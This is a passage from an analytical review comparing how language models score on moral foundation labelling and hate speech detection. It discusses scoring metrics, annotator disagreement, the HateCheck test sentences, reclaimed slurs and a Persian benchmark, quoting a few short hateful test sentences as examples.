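Claude's best F1 in July was 0.877, for detecting any moral content in the tweets with the simple prompt. That score is almost no evidence of its ability. By the formula above, about 79% of the tweets counted as moral under the any-annotator rule, so always answering yes would get an F1 of 0.88. Claude's balanced accuracy of 0.76 does show that it distinguished moral from nonmoral tweets.

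F1 also failed to reflect that the improved prompt made Claude worse at recognizing nonmoral tweets. With that prompt, Claude wrongly found moral content in 60% of them, up from 33%, and its balanced accuracy dropped to 0.67. Its F1 still rose to 0.90, because there were too few nonmoral tweets for the extra false alarms to lower it much.

With the simple prompt, Claude also did no better on authority and loyalty in the tweets than always answering yes would. Its F1 scores were 0.49 on authority and 0.43 on loyalty, while always answering yes would get 0.49 and 0.46.

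Balanced accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction when a label is rare. On Reddit in August, Claude found 92% of the purity cases and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the other comments, for a balanced accuracy of 0.91. The study doesn't report how common purity was under the estimated labels. If it applied to 50 of every 1,000 comments, Claude would find 46 of those 50 and wrongly flag 90 others. Only about a third of its purity labels would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.49.

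If purity also applied to 5% of tweets, the Twitter error rates would give an F1 of 0.43, almost the same as the 0.42 that counted as a failure in July. F1 would be 0.61 if purity applied to 10% of tweets and 0.77 at 20%. The August result therefore shows that Claude misses few of the tweets that the estimated labels mark as purity. A researcher collecting tweets about purity could still find that most of the tweets Claude selects are not about it.

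### GPT-4 and the majority vote

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, used a third rule, under which a foundation counts if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. Of the several models they tested on the Reddit corpus, GPT-4 did best. It first classified whether a comment had moral content, then named the foundations.

The team removed many of the difficult cases. It left out the comments on French politics because annotators agreed little about them. It also dropped comments that had only one annotator, left annotators unsure, or were labelled both moral and nonmoral. About 5,600 of nearly 17,900 comments remained.

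GPT-4's F1 was 0.81 for moral content in general and averaged 0.55 across the five foundations, from 0.69 for care down to 0.37 for purity and 0.30 for authority. Its errors were the opposite of Claude's in July. It found 70% of the cases, but only 48% of its labels were correct. For authority, it found 67%, and only 19% of its labels were correct. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but the opposite errors fit what the labelling rules would produce. When only one annotator in three applies a label, a majority rule discards it, so a model that applies the same label seems to over-label. The any-annotator rule keeps it, so a model that omits it seems to under-label.

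Bulla and colleagues also scored people the same way as the models. For each annotator, they took the comments on everyday life that the person had labelled, found the majority view of the other annotators, and compared both the person's and the models' labels with it.

| F1 on everyday comments | Moral or not | Five foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, two steps | 0.81 | 0.66 |
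| GPT-3.5, single prompt | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B, two steps | 0.70 | 0.57 |

MFTCXplain lacks a human benchmark of this kind. Trained annotators' scores fell by 0.25 when the question changed from whether a comment is moral to which foundations it expresses, while GPT-4's fell by 0.15. A large drop between a yes-or-no question and a choice of moral values therefore doesn't by itself show that a model reasons badly, because people who know the coding guide show the same drop.

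Bulla and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 leads people because its answers are closer to the reference, an average of human opinions, than one person's answers are. That doesn't mean it understands morality better. The best annotator for each foundation still scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.71 against 0.69 overall. Skorski and Landowska object that the ranking is statistically fragile and that strict majority voting leaves only the less ambiguous cases. The first objection is reasonable for the rare labels, because the recall figures for the best annotator on authority are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests that the comparison used only about four comments with that label.

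### How much annotators agree

The usual agreement figures for these corpora are harder to interpret than they look. Skorski and Landowska report PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for rare labels.

| Label | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
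| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | – |

Purity has the highest agreement score among the Reddit annotators, a PABAK of 0.83, but that score can't show that they agree on which comments are about purity. Purity is rare in that corpus, and two people who rarely use a label will agree on nearly every comment by leaving it off. About 10% of the Reddit comments count as purity under the any-annotator rule. If each of those comments had three annotators and only one chose purity, PABAK would still be about 0.86, even though no two annotators ever chose it for the same comment.

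For the Twitter corpus, Ren and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and can handle annotators who labelled different texts. They found low to moderate agreement on all five foundations, with noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. Claude also had its lowest F1 scores in July on authority, loyalty and purity. Part of the pattern arises because these foundations are rare, but it would also be expected if the same unclear cases were difficult for both the model and the annotators.

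Annotators appear to agree more on insults, with an average kappa of 0.75 for the Brazilian Instagram comments, but the texts, languages and statistics differ, so it is uncertain how much more they agree.

The evidence is mixed on whether better training makes coders agree more. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* describes six studies of people coding moral content, one of them with a large crowd. It reports that traditional methods gave rather low reliability and that more detailed training made little difference. Simpler training, which let coders treat the moral foundations as quick intuitions, produced acceptable agreement.

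Annotators' experience may matter more than their instructions. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people and several language models read the same detailed prompts and judged whether each of 150 passages was moralising. Three of the people had worked on the project for more than a year and the other two for a few months. The three experienced annotators agreed with one another most, so at least some of the disagreement came from inexperience rather than differing values. The models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they called 59% of the passages moralising, compared with 49% in the reference labels. The models that answered most consistently across prompts were also the least accurate, so consistency is not a reliable sign of correctness.

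### Predicting one annotator at a time

In June 2026, Ren and colleagues tested whether the Twitter annotators disagreed only out of carelessness, in which case nobody could predict who would disagree with whom. They trained a classifier to predict each annotator's own answers. They started with BERT, a small language model, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers and then into a score for each of three options: virtue, vice or absent. They then tried two ways of adjusting these scores for each of the original 23 annotators.

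The simpler version adds a fixed bias:

adjusted scores = scores from the text + bias of annotator j

The first version requires only 69 extra numbers, three for each annotator. It can represent an annotator who chooses "harm" more readily than others on any tweet, but not one who sees harm in different tweets than others do. The second version gives each annotator separate weights for turning the text's numbers into scores, so two annotators can respond to different features of the same tweet.

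| Macro-F1 on individual answers | Same prediction for everyone | With a bias for each annotator | With separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Purity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The gains were largest for authority and purity, where the annotators also agreed least. F1 for purity as a virtue rose from 0.34 to 0.60. Much of what looks like random error in the labels therefore comes from each annotator's habits.

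Some of these habits are simple, since the classifier did about as well when the team replaced the learned biases with counts of how often each person used each label. But an annotator's leanings weren't the same for every foundation. Two annotators who both favoured the vice label for care differed on fairness, where one used the virtue label less than average and the other used it more. The corpus includes information on the annotators' politics and moral values, but Ren and colleagues didn't have access to it, so they couldn't test whether the habits reflect moral outlook or only different readings of the coding guide.

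The gains may come partly from which tweets each annotator labelled. Annotators worked on different topics, so knowing who labelled a tweet helps predict which set it came from, and moral labels are much rarer in some sets than in others. BERT can recognise most topics from the text alone, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

The classifier with separate weights was better at predicting individual annotators' labels but worse at predicting the combined label. Its answer for each tweet was the average of its predictions for all 23 annotators, including many who had never seen a tweet on that topic. The version with simple biases did about as well as ordinary BERT on the combined labels. So this method helps explain disagreement, but it doesn't yet produce better labels for researchers who need a single answer.

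Other researchers regard disagreement as a fault to remove. *Noise audits improve moral foundation classification* argues that errors and disagreement in the training labels harm a classifier, and proposes measures for finding unreliable labels. One of these is entropy, which is highest when annotators divide evenly over a text. Removing high-entropy texts makes sense when the disagreement comes from slips and misreadings. But entropy also flags tweets that careful readers understand differently, and removing those makes a test easier without making the classifier better at the hard cases.

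One compromise is to train a model to reproduce the disagreement among annotators. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on "soft" labels that reflect how annotators' answers were divided, instead of a single winning label. This made the model's confidence match the variation among people more closely. Textual complexity and polarity made both people and the model less certain.

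A prompted model has none of this information about the annotators. For the English, Italian and Persian tweets in MFTCXplain, it had to match one annotator's choices in each language, with at most four examples to learn from. Ren and colleagues' classifier gained 0.10 on average when given the annotator's identity, even after training on thousands of tweets. The gain for a prompted model could be larger or smaller, but some of its errors on moral labels probably come from failing to predict an individual annotator's habits.

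## Hate speech without slurs: where detection also needs context

Trager and colleagues contrast moral reasoning, which depends on context, with a surface understanding of the text. If surface understanding is enough to detect hate speech, that would help explain the gap in scores. The Brazilian comments offer some support for this, since a model that only counted words found most of the insults. But detection also needs context when hate speech contains no insulting words or when a harmless post contains many.

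### When the words mislead

Explicit hate speech states its hostility to a group openly, while implicit hate speech leaves the reader to infer it from a comparison, a stereotype or a hint. Harmless sentences can also be mistaken for hate speech. *Beyond Traditional Classifiers* (Barakat and Jaf, 2025) gives the example "I hate seeing children being upset about their race", which contains the word "hate" and mentions race but expresses sympathy for the children.

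Counter-speech argues against hate speech and often has to quote it. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves, with pride or affection. All the examples below except the reclaimed slur come from HateCheck, a test suite that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021.

| Type | Example | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Women are just so sickening." | yes |
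| Implicit | "Putting an immigrant in charge is the biggest mistake anyone can make." | yes |
| Counter-speech | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | no |
| Negated stereotype | "Not all Muslims are terrorists." | no |
| Reclaimed slur | "Queer and proud." | no |
| Abuse of an individual | "You are human garbage." | no |

A program that flagged every sentence pairing a group with a hostile word would get the first example right and the third and fourth wrong.

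### Two small models and seven definitions

HateCheck has 3,728 short English sentences of 29 types, and each type tests one ability. Many come from templates that repeat the same sentence for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. Because 2,563 of the sentences are hateful, always answering "hate speech" gives an accuracy of 0.69.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) ran the suite on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each prompt contained one of seven definitions of hate speech. Three were general, two followed the policies of Meta and Reddit, one came from Croatian criminal law, and one was theoretical. The table gives Llama's lowest and highest accuracy across the seven definitions.

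| Type of sentence | Correct answer | Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | hate speech | 0.85–0.98 |
| Implicit derogation | hate speech | 0.81–0.89 |
| Negated hateful statements | not hate speech | 0.49–0.69 |
| Reclaimed slurs | not hate speech | 0.38–0.65 |
| Abuse of individuals | not hate speech | 0.15–0.45 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | not hate speech | 0.13–0.33 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hate speech | 0.03–0.34 |

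Llama's overall accuracy hardly varied, at 0.84 to 0.86, and did not reflect these failures. Its balanced accuracy, calculated from the error counts, was only 0.76 to 0.81, while Qwen's was 0.80 to 0.85.

Llama did well on implicit derogation, but partly because it was so ready to flag hostility towards a group. Mistral had the opposite weakness, missing 42% of implicit derogation when Melis and colleagues ran HateCheck with many definitions of hate speech. All three models they tested misclassified most counter-speech that quoted hate speech, with error rates from 77% to 94%.

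Better definitions helped only a little. One of Dragomir's definitions excludes criticism of hateful content, yet Llama still misjudged 78% of the quoted counter-speech under it. Of the 355 sentences Llama got wrong under every definition, 195 were counter-speech. These errors fit Dragomir's conclusion that both models detect hateful expressions more than hateful meaning.

The comparison between definitions is less reliable, because Dragomir kept HateCheck's original labels throughout. The theoretical definition excludes gender, so a model that followed it would label "Women are just so sickening" as not hateful and be marked wrong. The Croatian law concerns public incitement, and many of HateCheck's insults don't meet that standard. Qwen missed 18% of the hateful sentences under the Croatian definition, compared with 3% to 9% under the others, but it may have applied the law correctly in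 some of those cases.

### Newer models on the same sentences

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese companies and found balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). MiniMax M3.1 Flash had more trouble than the other three with quoted counter-speech, but still judged 84% of those sentences correctly. Llama 3 8B never judged more than 34% of them correctly.

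Models that can tell quoting hate speech from endorsing it are no longer unusual. But some of the improvement may come from models having seen HateCheck in training, because it has been public since 2021.

All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, nearly ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or a group that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, as in "You are human garbage." The models labeled these sentences hate speech and HateCheck doesn't, so the disagreement is about the definition. The Brazilian datasets would also have labeled them hate speech.

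Two of the models also treated women differently from other groups. Wang and Song took the 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups and compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six. Hy4 Preview missed the version about women in 30 templates, or 9.2%, compared with about 0.9% for the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 percentage points.

The models' stated reasons changed with the group. DeepSeek described "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal disdain without a protected target, but described the same sentence about trans people as disdain for a protected group. Hy4's reasons showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates.

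Some of the difference may be reasonable, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But this doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably narrow the gap. It also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants, whom the definition leaves out, from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants weren't on the list.

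### Real posts and reclaimed slurs

HateCheck's sentences are short and tidy, and models do much worse on real posts. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, tested seven models on six datasets. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models on HateCheck and on two collections of real posts. HateXplain contains mostly explicit hate, while Latent Hatred focuses on implicit hate.

| Model | HateCheck | HateXplain | Latent Hatred |
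|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.766 | 0.723 |
| Llama 8B | 0.927 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.832 | 0.702 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.851 | 0.571 | 0.485 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.16 from test sentences to real explicit posts, but by only another 0.04 from explicit to implicit posts. Llama scored slightly higher on implicit posts than on explicit ones. Implicitness is therefore only part of the difficulty. Real posts also lack context and have noisier labels. For example, one post in Latent Hatred that reads "hate white people" is labeled "non-hateful", which looks like a mistake.

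These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But 0.723 is a modest score on a yes-or-no question, where always giving the more common answer gets at least 0.50.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models, four systems built for moderation and Google's older Perspective API on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether its use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the community's majority, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system agreed with the community less often than expected by chance.

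About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only two systems beat the accuracy of always answering "reclaimed", and both needed a prompt that explained the difference. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on the systems. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community, which favours a reclaimed reading. A system that doesn't make this assumption can reasonably label more posts derogatory. Several moderation systems also return only a safety verdict, which Chance and Chang had to translate into "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

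Explanations in the prompt helped some models, but not always by making them better at interpreting the posts. When Chance and Chang stated in the prompt that reclaimed language was allowed, the F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it had mainly become more lenient.

### Disagreement between moderation systems

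Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used about 1.3 million generated sentences to test whether different systems agree about the same sentence, as they should if detecting hate speech were a matter of recognising certain words. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to act. The other sentences were positive or neutral.

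The comparison covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about education, class and interest groups such as animal rights activists. Hostile sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.42 from OpenAI's service and 0.94 from Mistral's. Average scores for hostile sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

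These numbers overstate the practical disagreement because the same score can mean different things in different systems. OpenAI's service appears to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a score of 0.50 leads to opposite decisions. The prompts also didn't define "hate speech". Attacks on "woke people" can reasonably score lower in a system that doesn't count political opinion as a protected characteristic.

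Positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people," show the different standards more clearly. When the slurs targeted Black people, Claude scored these sentences 0.86 or higher, while OpenAI's service scored them 0.14 or lower. Claude apparently treated the slur as hateful in any context, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the sentiment.

Fasching and Lelkes had no human judgements to compare the systems against, so they could not determine which one was right. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that they have since begun comparing the systems with people's perceptions. Their original results still show that the yes-or-no label depends on choices about groups, slurs and context, much as a moral label depends on a coding guide.

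### Safety training as practice

Developers train most chatbots to avoid producing hateful text, which may also teach the chatbots to recognise it. Developers have much less reason to teach a model to recognise when a tweet expresses "subversion". If training against hateful text improves detection, part of the gap in scores comes from what developers chose to train, and that part is weak evidence about moral reasoning in general.

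*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training. A 2025 preprint reported a strict accuracy of 78.7% for the safety-trained models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The version published in July 2026 lowers the first figure to 69.0% and leaves the second unchanged, which cuts the safety-trained models' advantage from 14.6 percentage points to 4.9.

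Even the smaller advantage may not come from safety training. The published version attributes the results to "censorship-as-deployed rather than safety alignment in isolation", because released models can also differ in other ways. Both groups also failed badly on irony, one of the hardest cases, so whatever practice the safety-trained models had did not cover it.

The safety-trained models were harder to sway with political personas, which are instructions to answer as someone with particular views. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that two larger models became more sensitive to hate speech against the left when given a left-wing persona, and against the right when given a right-wing one. Safety training may therefore make a model's verdicts steadier without making them more accurate.

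Training can also make a model flag too much. *Don't Go To Extremes*, a 2024 study of implicit hate speech, reported that Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 were excessively sensitive. In Chance and Chang's tests, the systems built for moderation were no better overall than the general-purpose models at recognising reclaimed slurs. Extra training on harmful content doesn't seem to be enough for a model to recognise when a hostile word is harmless.

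A proper test would give both tasks to one model before and after safety training. If practice explains part of the gap, the hate-speech score should rise while the moral score stays about the same. Until someone runs that test, practice remains a plausible but unmeasured cause. The Brazilian experiments are consistent with that explanation, because the models depended more on explanations of the moral labels than on a definition of hate speech.

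### Scoring the reasons for a hate label

A correct label can rest on a bad reason. Hu and Lee's HateXScore rates a model's explanation on four points, each from 0 to 1, and averages them:

- whether the explanation states a conclusion
- whether the words it quotes affect the verdict
- whether it names a protected group
- whether these elements fit together.

To score the second point, the program hides the quoted words and measures how much the model's estimated probability of hate speech changes. If hiding an insult lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.20, the explanation gets 0.70 for its quotation. If the explanation also states a conclusion and names the group, it gets 1 on each of the other points, and its overall score is (1 + 0.70 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.925.

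A model could be accurate and still explain its answers poorly. On HateCheck, Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 0.853 but scored only 0.156 for its quotations, so the words it gave as reasons usually had little to do with its answers. GPT-4o scored 0.813 for its quotations. It named a protected group in 98% of its explanations on HateXplain but only 78% on implicit hate, as one would expect when posts only hint at their targets.

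HateXScore also helps find doubtful labels. Three experts reviewed cases where a model's verdict contradicted the dataset. They preferred the model's verdict 75% of the time when its explanation scored above 0.5, and the dataset's label 77% of the time when the score was 0.5 or lower. But the experts could see the model's explanation, so a fluent one may have persuaded them.

An explanation can score high even when its verdict is wrong. One post labeled "non-hateful" combines the insult "white trash" with a condemnation of the Ku Klux Klan. An explanation that quotes the insult, names white people and calls the post hateful gets a perfect 1.0, although the post may well be aimed at the Klan.

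The measure also works better for explanations of "hateful" verdicts than of "non-hateful" ones. Under the published formula, an explanation for a "non-hateful" verdict can't score above 0.75, because it fails the consistency check if it names a protected group. But a good explanation of why counter-speech is harmless usually has to name such a group.

Knowing particular words still helps, alongside context. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with curated vocabularies of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek. One part of the system finds these terms and identifies which sense the writer intends, and the other detects whether a text attacks a group. In a human evaluation, the combined system did better than language models alone.

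### Easy items and hard ones

A high overall score can hide almost complete failure on a hard type of case. HateCheck has 173 sentences of quoted counter-speech, under 5% of the suite. With the most basic definition, Llama 3 8B got about 168 of them wrong, which lowered its accuracy by less than five points. The sarcastic Brazilian comments had similarly little weight. Scores of 0.90 on such material depend heavily on easy items.

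The same explanation works less well for MFTCXplain. Its average hate-speech score of 0.71 is close to GPT-4o's accuracy on real posts, and rude words alone could not separate the two classes in its English tweets. Nobody has published separate scores for its implicit and explicit tweets, so it is unknown how much easy items contribute to the average.

The contrast with moral labelling is much weaker on hard items. GPT-4o judged 72% of the Latent Hatred posts correctly. Claude's balanced accuracy on individual moral foundations averaged between 0.67 and 0.86, depending on how Skórski and Landowska combined the annotators' answers. The models and texts differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two tasks, but they don't suggest that detecting hard hate speech is much easier than recognising a moral foundation.

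Hate speech detection still requires judgement about context less often than moral labelling does. Many hateful posts contain an insult that is enough to determine the label, so a model can do well on them without inferring what the writer meant. In moral labelling, even a plainly worded tweet can fit several labels.

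## A 2026 Persian benchmark and the part played by culture

If the long list of moral labels causes much of the gap, the gap should shrink when both questions offer the same number of options. *From Triage to Impact*, a benchmark by Ghazal Kalhor and three colleagues, comes close to testing this. It covers 1,200 Persian posts and has four labels for harmfulness and four for morality. Persian is also one of the four languages in the 2025 study, so the results help in judging whether the low moral scores have a cultural cause.

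### Seven steps with a model's labels as the reference

The team took 348 posts from existing datasets and found the other 852 by searching X for keywords. For each post, a single prompt takes the model through seven steps:

1. sort the post as offensive language, hate speech, dangerous speech (which incites violence or serious harm) or not harmful
2. identify the group under attack and the aspect of its identity that the attack concerns
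3. name the tactics, such as slurs, dehumanisation or conspiracy theories
4. name the moral foundations, choosing from harm, betrayal, subversion and degradation
5. quote the words that support the answers on target, tactic and morality
6. state the underlying harmful narrative in one sentence
7. rate the severity and describe the likely impact.

The moral step has no label for cheating, so the most natural category for a post that calls officials thieves is missing. But the prompt is clearer about harm than the one in the 2025 study. It applies the harm label both to posts that accuse a group of causing harm and to posts that justify harming the group, so there is no ambiguity about which use the annotator meant.

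Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, produced the reference labels. To check them, two Persian-speaking engineering undergraduates independently labelled 100 posts, 25 from each category of the first step, and the first author settled their disagreements. The students chose the same category for 81 posts (a kappa of 0.74), and Gemini matched the settled label for 89. On moral foundations, Gemini's micro-F1 against the settled labels was 0.92, compared with 0.77 between the two students. The paper doesn't say whether the first author could see Gemini's labels while settling disagreements, which would have inflated Gemini's scores.

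The eight tested models are therefore scored on how closely they agree with another model, and they may share some of its tendencies. The one-sentence narratives show signs of this. Every model's narratives were closer in meaning to Gemini's (cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.75) than the students' were to each other's (0.59).

Gemini also supplied the search keywords, and the team dropped new posts that didn't fit one of the intended categories. This probably removed borderline cases and made the first step easier than it would be on ordinary posts.

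### Scores with similar numbers of options

The table gives micro-F1, with the number of options in brackets. In the first step, where each post gets one of four equally common labels, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

| Model | Harmfulness (4) | Target group (12) | Identity attacked (14) | Tactic (6) | Moral foundation (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
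| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| The two students, against each other | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

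The average moral score is only 0.02 below the average harmfulness score, compared with a difference of 0.39 for the Persian tweets in the 2025 study. All eight models also did better at naming the moral foundation than at naming the group under attack, a task that requires no moral theory but has 12 options. The paper concludes that performance generally declines as the steps demand finer reasoning, but these scores follow the number of options more closely.

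The models also score below the students by about the same amount on both questions, 0.08 for harmfulness and 0.07 for morality. This comparison is rough because the students labelled only 100 posts and the models are scored against Gemini.

Part of the improvement comes from an easier moral question. The steps after the first use only the 900 posts that Gemini labelled harmful, so the models never have to recognise a virtue or a text with no moral content. But the prompt requires a model to leave all later steps blank if it labels a post harmless, so a model that wrongly does so probably loses the moral point as well.

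Micro-F1 also inflates scores on the moral step. Models may give several moral labels, and a program that gave all four to every post would score 0.40 if posts had an average of one reference label, or 0.55 if they had 1.5. The paper doesn't report the average number of labels. Guessing on harmfulness scores only 0.25. After rescaling to set these baselines at zero, the average score is about 0.64 for harmfulness and between 0.35 and 0.51 for morality. The remaining gap is 0.13 to 0.29, a range that includes the 0.18 gap left after rescaling the 2025 scores.

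The gap is much larger in macro-F1, which averages 0.72 for harmfulness and 0.48 for morality, but the reported macro scores look unreliable. On tactics, Qwen3 Instruct has a micro-F1 of 0.605 and a macro-F1 of 0.069, a combination that is impossible with six tactics. If six scores average 0.069, none can be above 6 × 0.069, or 0.41, and micro-F1 can't exceed the highest of them. The average most likely included labels the model had invented or misspelt, each with a score of zero. GPT-5.2's moral macro-F1 of 0.38, against a micro-F1 of 0.78, may have the same cause.

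The quoted words are better evidence that the models have difficulty with morality in particular. The words that models quoted to support a moral label overlapped with Gemini's by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.61 for both targets and tactics. The students' quotations showed no such drop, overlapping by 0.76 for morality, 0.73 for targets and 0.80 for tactics. So the models often chose the right foundation without quoting the words that Gemini, and probably the students, would have used to support it.

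### Reasoning models

Some models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The benchmark includes two pairs in which one model reasons this way and a related one doesn't: DeepSeek R1 and V3, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3. Reasoning raised the harmfulness score by 0.06 for DeepSeek and 0.15 for Qwen3, but it changed the moral micro-F1 by only +0.02 and −0.01, respectively.

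Extra reasoning helped more with harmfulness than with moral labelling. This is consistent with the moral errors coming mainly from not knowing which labels the reference uses, rather than from too little reasoning. However, the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the DeepSeek models differ in more than reasoning.

Agreement with Gemini's four-point severity ratings, measured by weighted kappa, was higher for all eight models when they completed the earlier steps first than when they rated the post directly. The share of exact matches rose less consistently, and macro-F1 improved for only five of the eight.

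### English was no easier than Persian

Trager and colleagues link the models' low scores in Persian and Portuguese to the challenges of under-represented languages, and in Persian also to the non-Latin script. The scores averaged over both models and all three prompts don't fit that explanation.

| Average F1 | English | Italian | Persian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
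| Moral values | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Difference | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

English, these models' strongest language, has the lowest average moral score. Llama's moral score was higher in Persian than in English with every prompt. The gap between the two tasks is also nearly the same in all four languages, although it should be wider in Persian and Portuguese if unfamiliarity with a culture harmed moral labelling more than hate speech detection.

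A real language effect could still be hidden here, because each language has different tweets, sources and annotators. If the English tweets were harder, that would offset the models' better command of English. The moral averages also depend on very little data for some labels. The Persian tweets labelled degradation total 165 words, or four or five tweets of average length. If the moral score is a macro average, those few tweets determine about a tenth of it, and Italian's lead of 0.10 could come from one or two rare labels.

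The language of the prompt changed along with the language of the tweets, which is another complication. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire on the moral foundations in six languages and found that the same models' apparent values differed between languages. Purity scored unusually high in Hindi, for instance, while loyalty and authority were low relative to care in English. A Persian prompt may therefore change which foundation a model favours, even if the model understands Persian well.

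### What "God" signals

Trager and colleagues also compared the vocabulary associated with each label. For each label, they used software to find the five most typical words, meaning those used far more often in tweets that annotators had given that label than in other tweets. They then made the same lists from Llama's zero-shot labels.

The annotators' lists of typical words include "God" under purity in English, Italian and Portuguese. Llama's lists include it under care in Portuguese, under both purity and authority in Italian, and under nothing in English. Care is a reasonable label in Portuguese, where Llama's list for care also includes the verb "to bless", because someone who asks God to bless another person is expressing concern for them. The difference from the annotators is therefore not clearly a failure to recognise religious language. The result is also unreliable because purity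 is so rare. Llama's typical words for purity in English are "force", "find", "play", "hard" and a placeholder for usernames, which suggests that it gave the label to only a few unrelated tweets.

In other cases, Llama linked local political language to the same values as the annotators did. Both Portuguese lists for betrayal include "bolsonarotraidor" ("Bolsonaro traitor"), and both lists for loyalty include "FechadoComBolsonaro", a slogan of support for the president. In Persian, both lists for betrayal include the word for "homeland".

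Each set of lists has five words for each of ten labels, so the two sets could share up to 50 words per language. They share 11 in Portuguese, about 8 in Persian, 6 in English and 5 in Italian. Italian has the least overlap but the highest moral scores, so the overlap is a poor measure of how well Llama labelled individual tweets. It also doesn't support the idea that Llama disagreed most with the annotators in the less familiar languages.

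### Where a label depends on culture

The cultural explanation holds only if labelling these texts takes cultural knowledge and the models lack it. Trager and colleagues' test of the explanation also assumes that one annotator's labels can represent a culture. These three claims are independent of one another.

Good evidence shows that some labels depend on cultural knowledge, though most of it concerns hate speech. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers labelled each of the five versions, in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Only the German annotators considered the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hate speech, presumably because they connected it with the mass assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute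 over refugee policy.

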